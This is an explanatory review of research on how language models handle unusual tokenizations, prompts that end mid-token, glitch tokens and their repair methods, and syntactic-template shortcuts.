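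Jain and colleagues also tried typos, and the model solved more problems with misspelled prompts than with retokenized ones, even though retokenizing doesn't change the text a reader sees. They suggest that altering the text itself is why typos produce a wider variety of attempts. Another possible reason is that training text contains plenty of typos, and the tokenizer cuts a misspelled word in its usual way, whereas retokenized words almost never appear in training. The researchers also restricted the typos to the problem's description, so the two kinds of change may not have been equally severe.

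### Which stage of training makes models robust

Base models respond to unusual tokens quite differently from chat models. In *Broken Tokens?*, base models that received a request with one token per character wrote phrases such as "I aam glade tio hear". At best, about 32% of the words in their replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. The replies were sometimes relevant to the request, so the models had recovered at least part of its meaning.

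Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example instructions and responses. To find out what mattered in that stage, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways and measured the share of common words again. The share was 79% with normal fine-tuning, 7% when they left out the chat template and joined each instruction directly to its response, and 18% when they kept the template but filled both turns with consecutive parts of a single response. Replacing the template with plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels still worked. The model apparently had to learn that a reply is a separate turn and needn't continue the text before it.

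Two further tests suggest why this matters. A base and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B each repeated more than 90% of retokenized words correctly. The researchers then showed both models a misspelled word with canonical tokens next to a correctly spelled word with unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both models could recognise the words but couldn't tell unusual tokens from bad spelling. A base model continues a text in the style it finds, so it adds mistakes of its own, whereas a chat model has learned to answer badly written messages in normal prose.

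Jain and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B at successive points in pretraining. They compared the model's activations after it read a canonical prompt with its activations after it read retokenized versions. In most layers, the average difference shrank as training went on, though it never disappeared. It grew in the final layer, but that layer only rescales the previous layer's output, so the growth is hard to interpret.

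In another test, they placed a retokenized copy of a passage before the canonical version and told the model the two were identical. If the model could read the copy, it should predict the second version easily. The average surprise per token fell from about 2.5 to 0.06 on a logarithmic scale, so the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 8% to 94%. These figures are for the finished instruction-tuned model, but the copy also became increasingly useful during pretraining.

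The two papers therefore agree that base models learn to read unusual segmentations and that fine-tuning improves the results. On HumanEval, the failure rate with retokenized prompts fell once early in pretraining and again, more sharply, at supervised fine-tuning. But performance with canonical prompts improved at the same two points, so this result alone doesn't show that fine-tuning taught the model anything specific about segmentation. The experiments with the chat template are stronger evidence, although they used a model with only one billion parameters.

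### Why the results differ between languages

English is an easy case, because tokenizers usually give it a large share of the vocabulary and spaces separate its words. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages on six tasks. Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its performance with random segmentations, compared with about 12% in *Broken Tokens?*. The two papers used different tasks, so language may explain only part of the gap.

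| Model | Average canonical score | Loss with random segmentation (%) | Loss with one token per character (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9 | 20.9 |

These results complicate the finding in *Broken Tokens?* that stronger models are more robust. Llama and Qwen had nearly equal canonical scores, but Llama lost about twice as much. Gemma scored highest, yet it lost more than Qwen when every character had its own token. Jain and colleagues also found mixed results on HumanEval. Better models usually did better on retokenized prompts too, but the size of the loss depended on the model family. Larger Qwen3 models lost less. On maths problems, the loss fell from 21.1% with 4 billion parameters to 16.2% with 14 billion.

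The papers also disagree about which type of question is affected more. *Broken Tokens?* found that all three models kept more of their performance on short-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones. The researchers suggest that a model writing a longer answer benefits from reading its own normally tokenized words. Ghosh and Jyothi report that short-answer questions were more sensitive. But they tested only two short-answer tasks, and Gemma lost just 7.9% on one of them, so the choice of tasks may explain the disagreement.

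Ghosh and Jyothi connect the differences between languages to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word. On a translated set of science questions, the model was more likely to get a question wrong after retokenization if the tokenizer already cut that question into more pieces. This was true in all four languages they report, but the relationship was much weaker in Basque and Italian than in English and Chinese. They say other factors, such as the amount of training text in each language, could also be responsible.

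Extreme fragmentation can have the opposite effect, because it leaves little text to cut further. Qwen's tokenizer cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, so an average sentence has only about 13 valid segmentations, compared with about 10⁶⁰ for Gemma's. With random segmentation, Qwen's score on the science questions fell only from 54.3% to 52.6%. Because so few segmentations were possible, Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and similar languages out of the main comparison.

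They also tested whether longer sequences alone caused the losses, using only segmentations with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one. When the new sequence was up to 5% longer, accuracy still fell by an average of about 2.8 points across 24 languages, with drops of 7.8 points in Hungarian and 0.1 in English. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the losses, but segmentations this close in length probably also keep more of the original tokens, which would make them easier for the model to process.

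Unusual segmentations can also weaken a model's safety training.

### When a prompt ends in the middle of a token

Retokenization requires direct control over the token numbers, but ordinary typing can cause a related problem at the end of a prompt. Suppose someone asks a base model to continue "Hello wor", which the tokenizer splits into "Hello" and " wor". The obvious next token is "ld", but " world" was always a single token in training, so the model never saw " wor" followed by "ld". It learned, in effect, that "ld" does not come after " wor".

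*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in OLMo2-1B. After "Hello wor", the model gave "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gave " world" a probability of about 0.03, about 60 times as high, even though the prompt contains less information.

A space at the end of a prompt has the same effect. The token for "Paris" normally includes the space before it. If the prompt already ends in a space, the model has to produce "Paris" without one, but a separate space token rarely comes before an ordinary word in its training data. Prompting guides therefore advise against a trailing space.

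People who use chatbots rarely meet this token-boundary problem, because the chat template puts a marker between their message and the reply. In English, users can also easily avoid it by ending the prompt on a complete word. The problem matters more for software that continues a text directly, such as code completion tools, and for writing systems without spaces between words.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines prompts that end where a person might naturally stop. In Chinese, the words for "is" and "a" can form a single token (是一个), so a prompt that ends after "is" cuts that token in two. In German, Qwen's tokenizer splits "Eigelb" (egg yolk) into "E", "igel" and "b", so the boundary between "Ei" and "gelb" falls inside a token. In Python, the three characters "():" can be one token. Across seven tokenizers, 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fell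 inside a token. The range in German was 3% to 38%. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's.

The researchers then gave models a sentence or a piece of code to repeat, along with the beginning of the repetition, so the models only had to copy the rest. Qwen3-32B continued the Chinese sentences correctly 93.9% of the time when that beginning ended at a token boundary, but only 15.4% of the time when it ended at a word boundary inside a token. For code, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 5.1%.

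These figures apply only to prompts that cut a token, which the researchers selected deliberately. Some errors were minor, such as an extra space or a different phrase with the same meaning, although a missing character in code can stop a program from working. Larger models did no better, and some did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text, and therefore give unfamiliar sequences a lower probability.

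Models have been found to cope well with unusual tokens when they can read a word in unfamiliar pieces and then answer in normal tokens. Continuing "Hello wor" is a different task because the model has to write the second half of an unfamiliar sequence itself, which its training has made very unlikely.

### Token healing and byte-level sampling

Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model write that part again. For "Hello wor", the program deletes " wor" and accepts only new text that starts with " wor", so the model can produce " world". One token may not be the right amount to remove, but if the program removes more, the model may rebuild the deleted text from an unusual combination of tokens, which Hayase and colleagues think can make its predictions worse.

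Their own method, ByteSampler, considers every token sequence that the tokenizer could have produced for a text beginning with the prompt. Only the last token may extend beyond the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "th" in the toy vocabulary with tokens for "th" and "the". Normal tokenization commits the model to "th", after which "e" is very unlikely because "the" has its own token. ByteSampler considers both tokens. If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and "th" a probability of 0.1, ByteSampler chooses "the" in 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% of cases. Otherwise it chooses "th", which might lead to "this". The model then continues with normal tokens.

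A long prompt can be segmented in an enormous number of ways, but ByteSampler has to check only a few. A sequence is canonical exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so the program can discard a candidate as soon as it finds a non-canonical pair. The remaining candidates differ only near the end of the prompt. In one test, fixing the end of a prompt took an average of 0.72 extra tokens of computation.

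The same calculation can produce text one byte at a time. The program groups the possible sequences by the next byte and adds up their probabilities. This is slower, but it lets models with different tokenizers make a joint prediction, because they all use the same 256 bytes.

Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random points and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. It was right 29.5% of the time with no remedy, 71.6% with token healing and 81.6% with ByteSampler. Token healing reached 76.3% when it removed two tokens instead of one, and 75.4% when it removed four. Xu and colleagues found the following results for Qwen3-32B on the repetition task.

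| Text | Prompt ends inside a token (%) | With token healing (%) | With ByteSampler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.4 | 99.1 | 100 |
| German | 16.4 | 83.2 | 100 |
| Code | 5.1 | 94.1 | 100 |

Another approach is to vary the tokens during training. DeepSeek randomly split some punctuation tokens when it trained its V3 model, but it didn't publish a test of how much this helped.

### Tokens that contain part of a character

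A token can also end in the middle of a character. UTF-8, the usual text encoding, stores the Chinese character 中 as three bytes: 228, 184 and 173. Because byte-pair encoding merges bytes, it can create a token that contains only the first two. That token isn't readable text until one of 64 possible bytes follows it and completes a character. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokenizer whose vocabulary is smaller than the full set of Unicode characters must either leave some text without a representation or allow sequences that aren't valid text.

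In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that models depend heavily on the tokens next to these incomplete tokens. In training, an incomplete token usually appears beside only a few others. The researchers paired incomplete tokens that form valid text together but almost never occur side by side, and used these "improbable bigrams" to show that incomplete tokens are fragile next to unfamiliar ones. Both tokens in a pair may be common in other combinations, so a search for rare tokens could miss the problem.

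## What are glitch tokens, and do current models still have them?

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that a model handles wrongly. The tokenizer can produce them from ordinary-looking text, without a typo or unusual segmentation. Estimates of their share of a model's vocabulary range from well under 1% to almost 20%. Most of that gap comes from how researchers define a failure.

### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

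In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding glitch tokens by accident while clustering the token embeddings of GPT models. They looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, expecting a typical member, but the same few strings kept turning up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, these tokens lay close to the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary.

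A web search explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT. When told to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it wrote "182". An older GPT-3 model gave stranger replies to similar requests, including "I can't hear you" and "You are a banana." Some of its answers changed between runs even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that no next token was clearly more likely than the others, so tiny rounding errors decided the outcome.

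They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. An automatic check cleared all but a few thousand, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 problem tokens, of which they called about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused cases were often fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", and "ignty", which it repeated as "sovereignty". Those are sensible guesses at what a user meant, unlike "distribute". Many later tests count both kinds as failures.

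By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT no longer showed the behaviour, although older models still did.

### Why vocabularies contain strings that models hardly know

Developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, usually from a smaller collection of text. Byte-pair encoding gives a string its own vocabulary entry if it appears often enough in that collection. If the developers later leave the pages containing the string out of the model's training text, the entry remains, but the model has almost no examples to learn its meaning from. Many of the tokens found in 2023 look like Reddit usernames, field names from online shops or messages from game logs, which fits this explanation.

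*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports more direct evidence from StarCoder2, a family of programming models whose developers published the tokenizer's training data. The paper traces several long tokens to a single document that demonstrated very long variable names in Java, and some Swiss German tokens to one file of solutions to a word game. A string can therefore become a token by being repeated many times in one document.

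Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. The tokenizer had to build " TheNitrome" before it could build " TheNitromeFan", and the shorter token kept its own entry. The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever "Fan" follows, so the shorter one appears only in the few texts that have " TheNitrome" without "Fan".

If glitch tokens come mainly from a mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's training text, models that share a tokenizer should have different numbers of them depending on their training data. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, had 10 faulty tokens among its 993 most suspicious. OLMo v1.7, which uses that tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 178 among 993. The two models also differ in size and training method, but models that use GPT-2's tokenizer show the same pattern. In the two GPT-2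 models tested, 49 and 67 tokens failed, compared with 200 in GPT-J. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

### What happens to an unused embedding

At each training step, the model reads a batch of text and adjusts its weights to predict that text better. If a token isn't in the batch, its input embedding gets no such adjustment. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step so that they don't grow too large. For a token that never appears, this shrinking is the only change. With a learning rate η and a weight decay λ, the length of its embedding after n steps is

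lengthₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ × length₀

A learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1 give ηλ = 0.00001. After 200,000 steps, the embedding has shrunk to 0.99999²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻² ≈ 14% of its original length. The learning rate usually falls during training. If it fell steadily from 0.0001 to zero, its average would be half as large and about 37% of the length would remain.

This calculation fails for models that use one shared table for input and output embeddings. For every prediction, the model uses that table to score every entry in the vocabulary, and training keeps pushing down the scores of tokens that are never correct. As a result, the embeddings of unused tokens move in a similar direction rather than just shrinking.

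It also fails if the developers apply weight decay differently. In GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models, weight decay shrinks only the embeddings of tokens in the current batch, so a token that never appears in training keeps its starting values. The first version of OLMo applied no weight decay to embeddings at all. Starting values are usually small, so a short embedding can still be a useful warning sign in such models, but its length won't approach zero.

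### Three ways to find glitch tokens

Asking a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so Land and Bartolo use the model's embeddings to choose which tokens to test. They first set aside tokens that contain only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer can never produce. They find the second group by decoding each token to text and tokenizing that text again. If the result isn't the original token, no typed text will produce that token.

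Next they rank what remains. For a model with separate input and output embeddings, they rank tokens by the length of the input embedding, shortest first. For a model with a shared table, they take some tokens that are known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and average their embeddings to get a reference direction u. They then calculate how far each embedding e points away from it:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

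The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A small distance suggests that the model has treated the token like the placeholders.

Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% with three prompts that make copying as easy as possible. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows it copying the token many times before asking for one more copy. A normal token gets a high probability on these prompts. Land and Bartolo confirm a token as under-trained only if its probability stays below 1% on all three. To check the ranking, they ran the prompts on the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7 and found 191 faulty tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2%.

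This ranking relies on prior knowledge of what a neglected embedding looks like. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for uncertainty instead. They ask the model to repeat a token t and measure the entropy of its prediction:

H(t) = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the probability of each vocabulary entry v as the next token. The entropy is zero if the model is certain of one answer and about 2.3 if it considers ten answers equally likely. From a starting token, GlitchMiner finds the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings. It uses the gradient of the entropy to estimate the value for each neighbour:

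Ĥ(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e_t − e_t₀)

The estimate assumes that entropy changes at a constant rate. This is a fair approximation only over short distances, so the search stays among close neighbours. The program runs the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates and uses the one with the highest measured entropy as the next starting point. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model also fails to repeat it with two other prompt templates.

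Across ten models, the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner tested contained an average of 612 glitch tokens, about 10% more than earlier methods found with the same number of tests. But a search for high entropy would be late to reach tokens that a model gets confidently wrong, because its entropy on them is low. In 2023, for example, when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute".

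GlitchQuiz, from an earlier paper by some of the GlitchPatch researchers, uses a broader definition. Tang and colleagues asked the model to repeat each token in its vocabulary exactly, spell it character by character and count its characters. They labeled a token a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks.

### How many tokens are faulty?

By that standard, between 11.86% and 19.50% of the vocabulary failed in the ten models that Tang and colleagues tested. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, had the lowest rate, and the much older Mistral-7B had the highest. Land and Bartolo had typically found rates of 0.1% to 1%. They counted 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Minor differences between the two Llama versions can hardly explain a fortyfold increase.

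Tang and colleagues recounted their results under narrower definitions. The table expresses their counts for five of the models as percentages of the vocabulary.

| Model | Fails to repeat (%) | Fails to repeat or spell (%) | Fails any of the three tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 12.9 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0 | 13.4 | 18.4 |
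| Mistral-7B | 9.6 | 13.8 | 19.5 |

Dropping the spelling and counting tasks roughly halves the rates but still leaves 11,733 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, about 21 times Land and Bartolo's count. They tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, but that isn't the main reason for the gap either, because testing all of OLMo's vocabulary added just 16.

The more likely reason is that the two studies define a failure to repeat differently. Land and Bartolo surround the token with copies of itself and accept it as normal if the model gives it at least a 1% chance on one prompt. GlitchQuiz uses a plain request and requires the output to match byte for byte. A model that answers "website" to "bsite" fails, and so would one that left out a leading space. Land and Bartolo saw models leave out leading spaces often enough that they designed their prompts around it. They also excluded partial characters,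 while Tang and colleagues tested them. The smaller count therefore covers tokens that a model can barely produce, while the larger one also includes many that it can produce but tends to alter.

The counting task raises a different problem, because models can be bad at counting letters in any word. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens failed only that task. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of every vocabulary passed it, so the failures belong to particular tokens. But a general weakness could still show up mainly on longer or stranger strings. The two Llama models have identical vocabularies, yet the larger one had 6,148 fewer glitch tokens, and a smaller share of its glitch tokens failed only the counting task. The quiz is therefore probably measuring the model's overall ability to some extent.

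Quiz failures are also weak evidence of failures in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues therefore sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested them in three more natural tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying a full sentence and completing code that used the token as a name. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. Running the same tasks with normal tokens would show how much of that failure rate is due to the tokens rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

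Glitch tokens are also much rarer in text than in the vocabulary. Across four common benchmarks, only 1.9% of the test questions contained one. The share was 7.6% for the programming tasks in HumanEval, because code contains many of the odd compound names that become glitch tokens. Across all four benchmarks, Tang and colleagues managed to replace the glitch token in 489 questions, and this changed whether the answer was correct in only seven.

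### What outsiders can tell about closed models

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's embeddings, but strings that fail in an open model with the same tokenizer are good candidates for glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo put such strings into a list of made-up passwords and asked closed models to reformat the list without changing the passwords. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o altered many of the strings. Claude 2.1 also failed on some, but none of the same candidates caused errors in the Claude 3 models. Anthropic appears to have changed its tokenizer between the two, so the strings may no longer have been single tokens, and Claude 3 could have had other glitch tokens.

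GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer, which GPT-5 and gpt-oss also use. OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights in 2025, so outsiders could use them to look for glitch tokens in GPT-5. An online analysis that September found about 936 tokens with very short embeddings, of length about 2. Most were reserved entries or single bytes that never occur in valid text, as the weight decay explanation predicts.

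The glitch tokens were among the vocabulary's many phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites and its words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. Some of these had embedding lengths of around 200, not far below those of common English tokens such as " code", at 244. A search for short embeddings would have missed the Abkhaz word for "population". When asked to repeat it, GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". GPT-5 seems to have learned roughly what the token means without learning how it is spelled.

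The analysis also tested the GPT-5 and gpt-oss models on translating 50 of the Chinese tokens, four times each. The models translated some phrases correctly every time and never got others right, whereas Claude 4, the control, was always correct. A model can hardly translate a token that was not in its training data, so the correct answers suggest that those phrases were. Those phrases also tended to have more search results on GitHub, although that may only mean they are more common online.

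Commenters objected that many things affect the length of an embedding, and that only controlled experiments could separate them. For example, the fragment "ocode" has one of the longest embeddings, probably because the tokenizer splits " pseudocode" into " pseud" and "ocode". They also pointed out that a short embedding indicates an unused token only if the input and output embeddings are separate and weight decay acts on them. That is a fair objection to using length alone, but it matters less for the 936 short embeddings, because reserved entries and impossible bytes are likely to be unused whatever their length. Another commenter asked whether it mattered that the models had seen such phrases. The reply was that companies are known to collect text from all over the internet but usually filter out unwanted content, so these phrases suggest that the filters could be better.

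There is little evidence that newer closed models have glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues state that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite only a user's bug report about endless repetition and the online post about unfinished phrases. Both symptoms can occur without a faulty vocabulary entry.

### Why "fortawesome" fails and "fort awesome" doesn't

The error is easier to trace in Tang and colleagues' example of the icon library, which the model mistook for a fort-building game when the space was missing. The tokenizer splits "fort awesome" at the space and produces normal tokens, but without the space it merges all the letters into the single token "fortawesome".

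GlitchPatch tests whether the model doesn't know the name in its joined form. It keeps the text as "fortawesome" but replaces the one token with several normal tokens that spell the same letters. The model then gives the relevant answer. Since the text hasn't changed, the model must already have had the knowledge but failed to retrieve it from the single token.

### Why deleting a merge rule causes new errors

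Tang and colleagues tried to repair two models by deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer leaves each one as two shorter tokens. Both models got slightly worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens, or about 8,100, but about 10,300 normal tokens began to fail. This raised the share of faulty tokens from 17.2% to 18.9%.

The damage occurs because the tokenizer builds longer tokens from shorter ones. The fragment "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, but the tokenizer also uses it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, which the model handles badly. Similarly, deleting the rule for "th" in the toy vocabulary prevents the tokenizer from building "the".

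Deleting more rules split each glitch token into smaller pieces, but it harmed even more normal tokens and didn't reliably fix more glitch tokens. As the pieces got smaller, the fix rate for Llama went from 36.8% to 33.1% to 37.8%, while the rate for Qwen rose and then fell.

### Replacing one token number at a time

GlitchPatch doesn't change the merge rules. After the tokenizer runs as usual, the program searches the finished sequence for the numbers of known glitch tokens. When "rastructure" appears as a token, the program replaces its number with the numbers of other tokens that together decode to the same bytes. The word "Infrastructure" is a single token with its own number, so the program leaves it unchanged.

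Most of the work goes into choosing the replacement for each token in advance. GlitchPatch treats the positions between bytes as stops on a route. Any normal token in the vocabulary that matches the bytes between two stops can connect them, so every route from start to end spells the original string. To narrow these down, it estimates how often the model fails on each token in a route and on each neighbouring pair. The eight best routes go on to full testing. A route has to pass one repetition, one spelling and one counting test, and then receives a score from twelve further prompts:

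U = (failures fixed / 12) − 2 × (successes broken / original successes) − 0.02 × (tokens added / 8)

Suppose the model passes six of the twelve prompts with the original token. A replacement that fixes five of the six failures, breaks one success and adds two tokens scores 5/12 − 2 × 1/6 − 0.02 × 2/8 ≈ 0.08. GlitchPatch requires more than 0.05, so this replacement remains a candidate. If it broke a second success, its score would drop to about −0.26. The highest-scoring replacement must also pass four new prompts, and if it fails any, the program keeps the original token.

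On average, this fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens in the ten models and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. The choice of segmentation matters here, although models often cope with unusual ones. Replacing each glitch token with its two halves fixed only 38% to 44% in three of the models, and splitting it into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens had no alternative spelling, because they were single bytes or very short strings.

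No normal token began to fail, but this follows from the design. If the program doesn't change a token's number, the model receives the same input as before.

Earlier repairs change the model itself. Tang and colleagues ran three of them on the same ten models.

| Method | What it changes | Mean fix rate (%) | Added response time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations in the later layers, as the model runs | 24.6 | about 9 |
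| GlitchEdit | The glitch token's embedding, which it mixes with those of normal neighbours | 58.4 | none |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained component that glitch tokens switch on | 70.7 | about 1 |
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.1 | under 0.1 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards GlitchPatch, because the method chooses replacements by testing them on repetition, spelling and counting, and the fix rate measures the same three skills with different wording. In the more natural tasks, average accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. This gain is smaller than the fix rate suggests, but it still beat the best rival by almost ten points. The four methods ranked the same when only repetition failures counted. Tang and colleagues also report fewer unsafe replies to harmful requests containing glitch tokens after the repair. They plan to release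 the code and data on publication.

A company could use GlitchPatch without altering a model it has already tested and deployed. Building the list of replacements took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors, and the company would need to rebuild it after every change to the weights. The repair works only on input, so it can't help when a model fails to write a glitch token correctly in its answer.

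To prevent glitch tokens, Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training data, and checking that every vocabulary entry produces the same token when decoded and tokenized again. They also suggest looking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change.

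## When does sentence structure override meaning?

A model can also make mistakes on a sentence made entirely of ordinary tokens. If a sentence pattern usually appeared with one kind of answer in training, the model may give that kind of answer whenever the pattern appears, even when the words call for something else. Researchers found related shortcuts before chat models existed.

### Shortcuts in inference tests

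*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by relying only on the words the two sentences share. But a model that does this will also wrongly accept "The actor paid the judge" after "The actor was paid by the judge". The paper tests for three such shortcuts.

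| Shortcut | The model accepts a hypothesis if | Example of a wrong inference |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | the premise contains all its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | it is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

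These shortcuts usually gave the right answer in the training data. In MNLI, a standard collection of inference examples, lexical overlap was right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set of 30,000 examples in which each shortcut fails half the time. They tested four models, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. All four were almost always right when the shortcuts worked, but when the shortcuts failed, accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on examples that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

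Other research had shown that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, so it had some of the grammatical information it needed. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training examples did too little to encourage its use. Adding examples like theirs to the training set made the errors less severe.

A model that uses the lexical overlap shortcut ignores sentence structure. Shaib and colleagues looked for the reverse problem, in which a model relies on structure and neglects the words.

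### Templates and domains

A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. A domain is a subject area or type of task, such as geography. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive of a domain if it is much more common there than in the training data as a whole:

P(template | domain) ≫ P(template)

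If most questions with the Paris template ask for a country, a model can answer them correctly by linking the template to countries. The shortcut fails when a question about food uses the same template, because "France" is the wrong kind of answer.

To find out what a model relies on, the researchers wrote five versions of each prompt.

| Version | Example | Keeps the template? | Keeps the meaning? |
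|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that understands the question should answer "France" only to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions. If it also answers "France" to the antonym and disfluent versions, it may have memorised that Paris goes with France, or it may rely on a link between template and domain. If it has memorised the pair, it should give that answer whatever the template, but if it relies on the link, its accuracy should fall when the question uses a template from another domain.

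### An experiment with one template per domain

Shaib and colleagues created such a link on purpose by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements built from facts in Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. The template for countries was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". All the templates were this vague so that their words gave no clue to the domain. In the cross-domain test, the researchers put a pair such as Paris and France into the template for another type of fact.

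The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models, first with the domain's own template and then with one from another domain.

| Version | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
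| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Switching to another domain's exact template lowered scores by about 50 points on average. Neither a larger model nor instruction tuning removed the effect. The 13B model also scored 0.93 with both synonyms and antonyms, which Shaib and colleagues take as evidence that syntax can override meaning.

But not every antonym prompt reverses the meaning. The one for countries reads "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". "Lack" and "detachment" nearly cancel out, so "France" is still a reasonable completion.

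The disfluent prompts are a better test of whether structure alone is enough, and the models scored only 0.13 to 0.24 on them in the prompts' own domain, so the well-known answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical. The 13B model scored 0.84 on paraphrases, which keep the meaning but not the template, and 0.13 on disfluent prompts, which keep the template but not the meaning. If the sequence of parts of speech determined the answer, the model would have scored higher on the disfluent prompts. In the country template, the synonym and antonym versions also keep small words such as "is", "to" and "a", most of which the disfluent version replaces, so the models may have learned a mixture of sentence pattern and familiar wording.

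The vague wording also makes the cross-domain drop harder to interpret. In one test, the 7B model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province". This counted as an error because the expected answer was "Spain". But in training, that template had always introduced a thing's type, and nothing in the sentence indicates that the answer should be a country. The experiment shows that models readily learn to use a template as a clue to the domain when they have few other clues, but not that the template would override the meaning of a clearly worded question.

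### Do existing models use the same shortcut?

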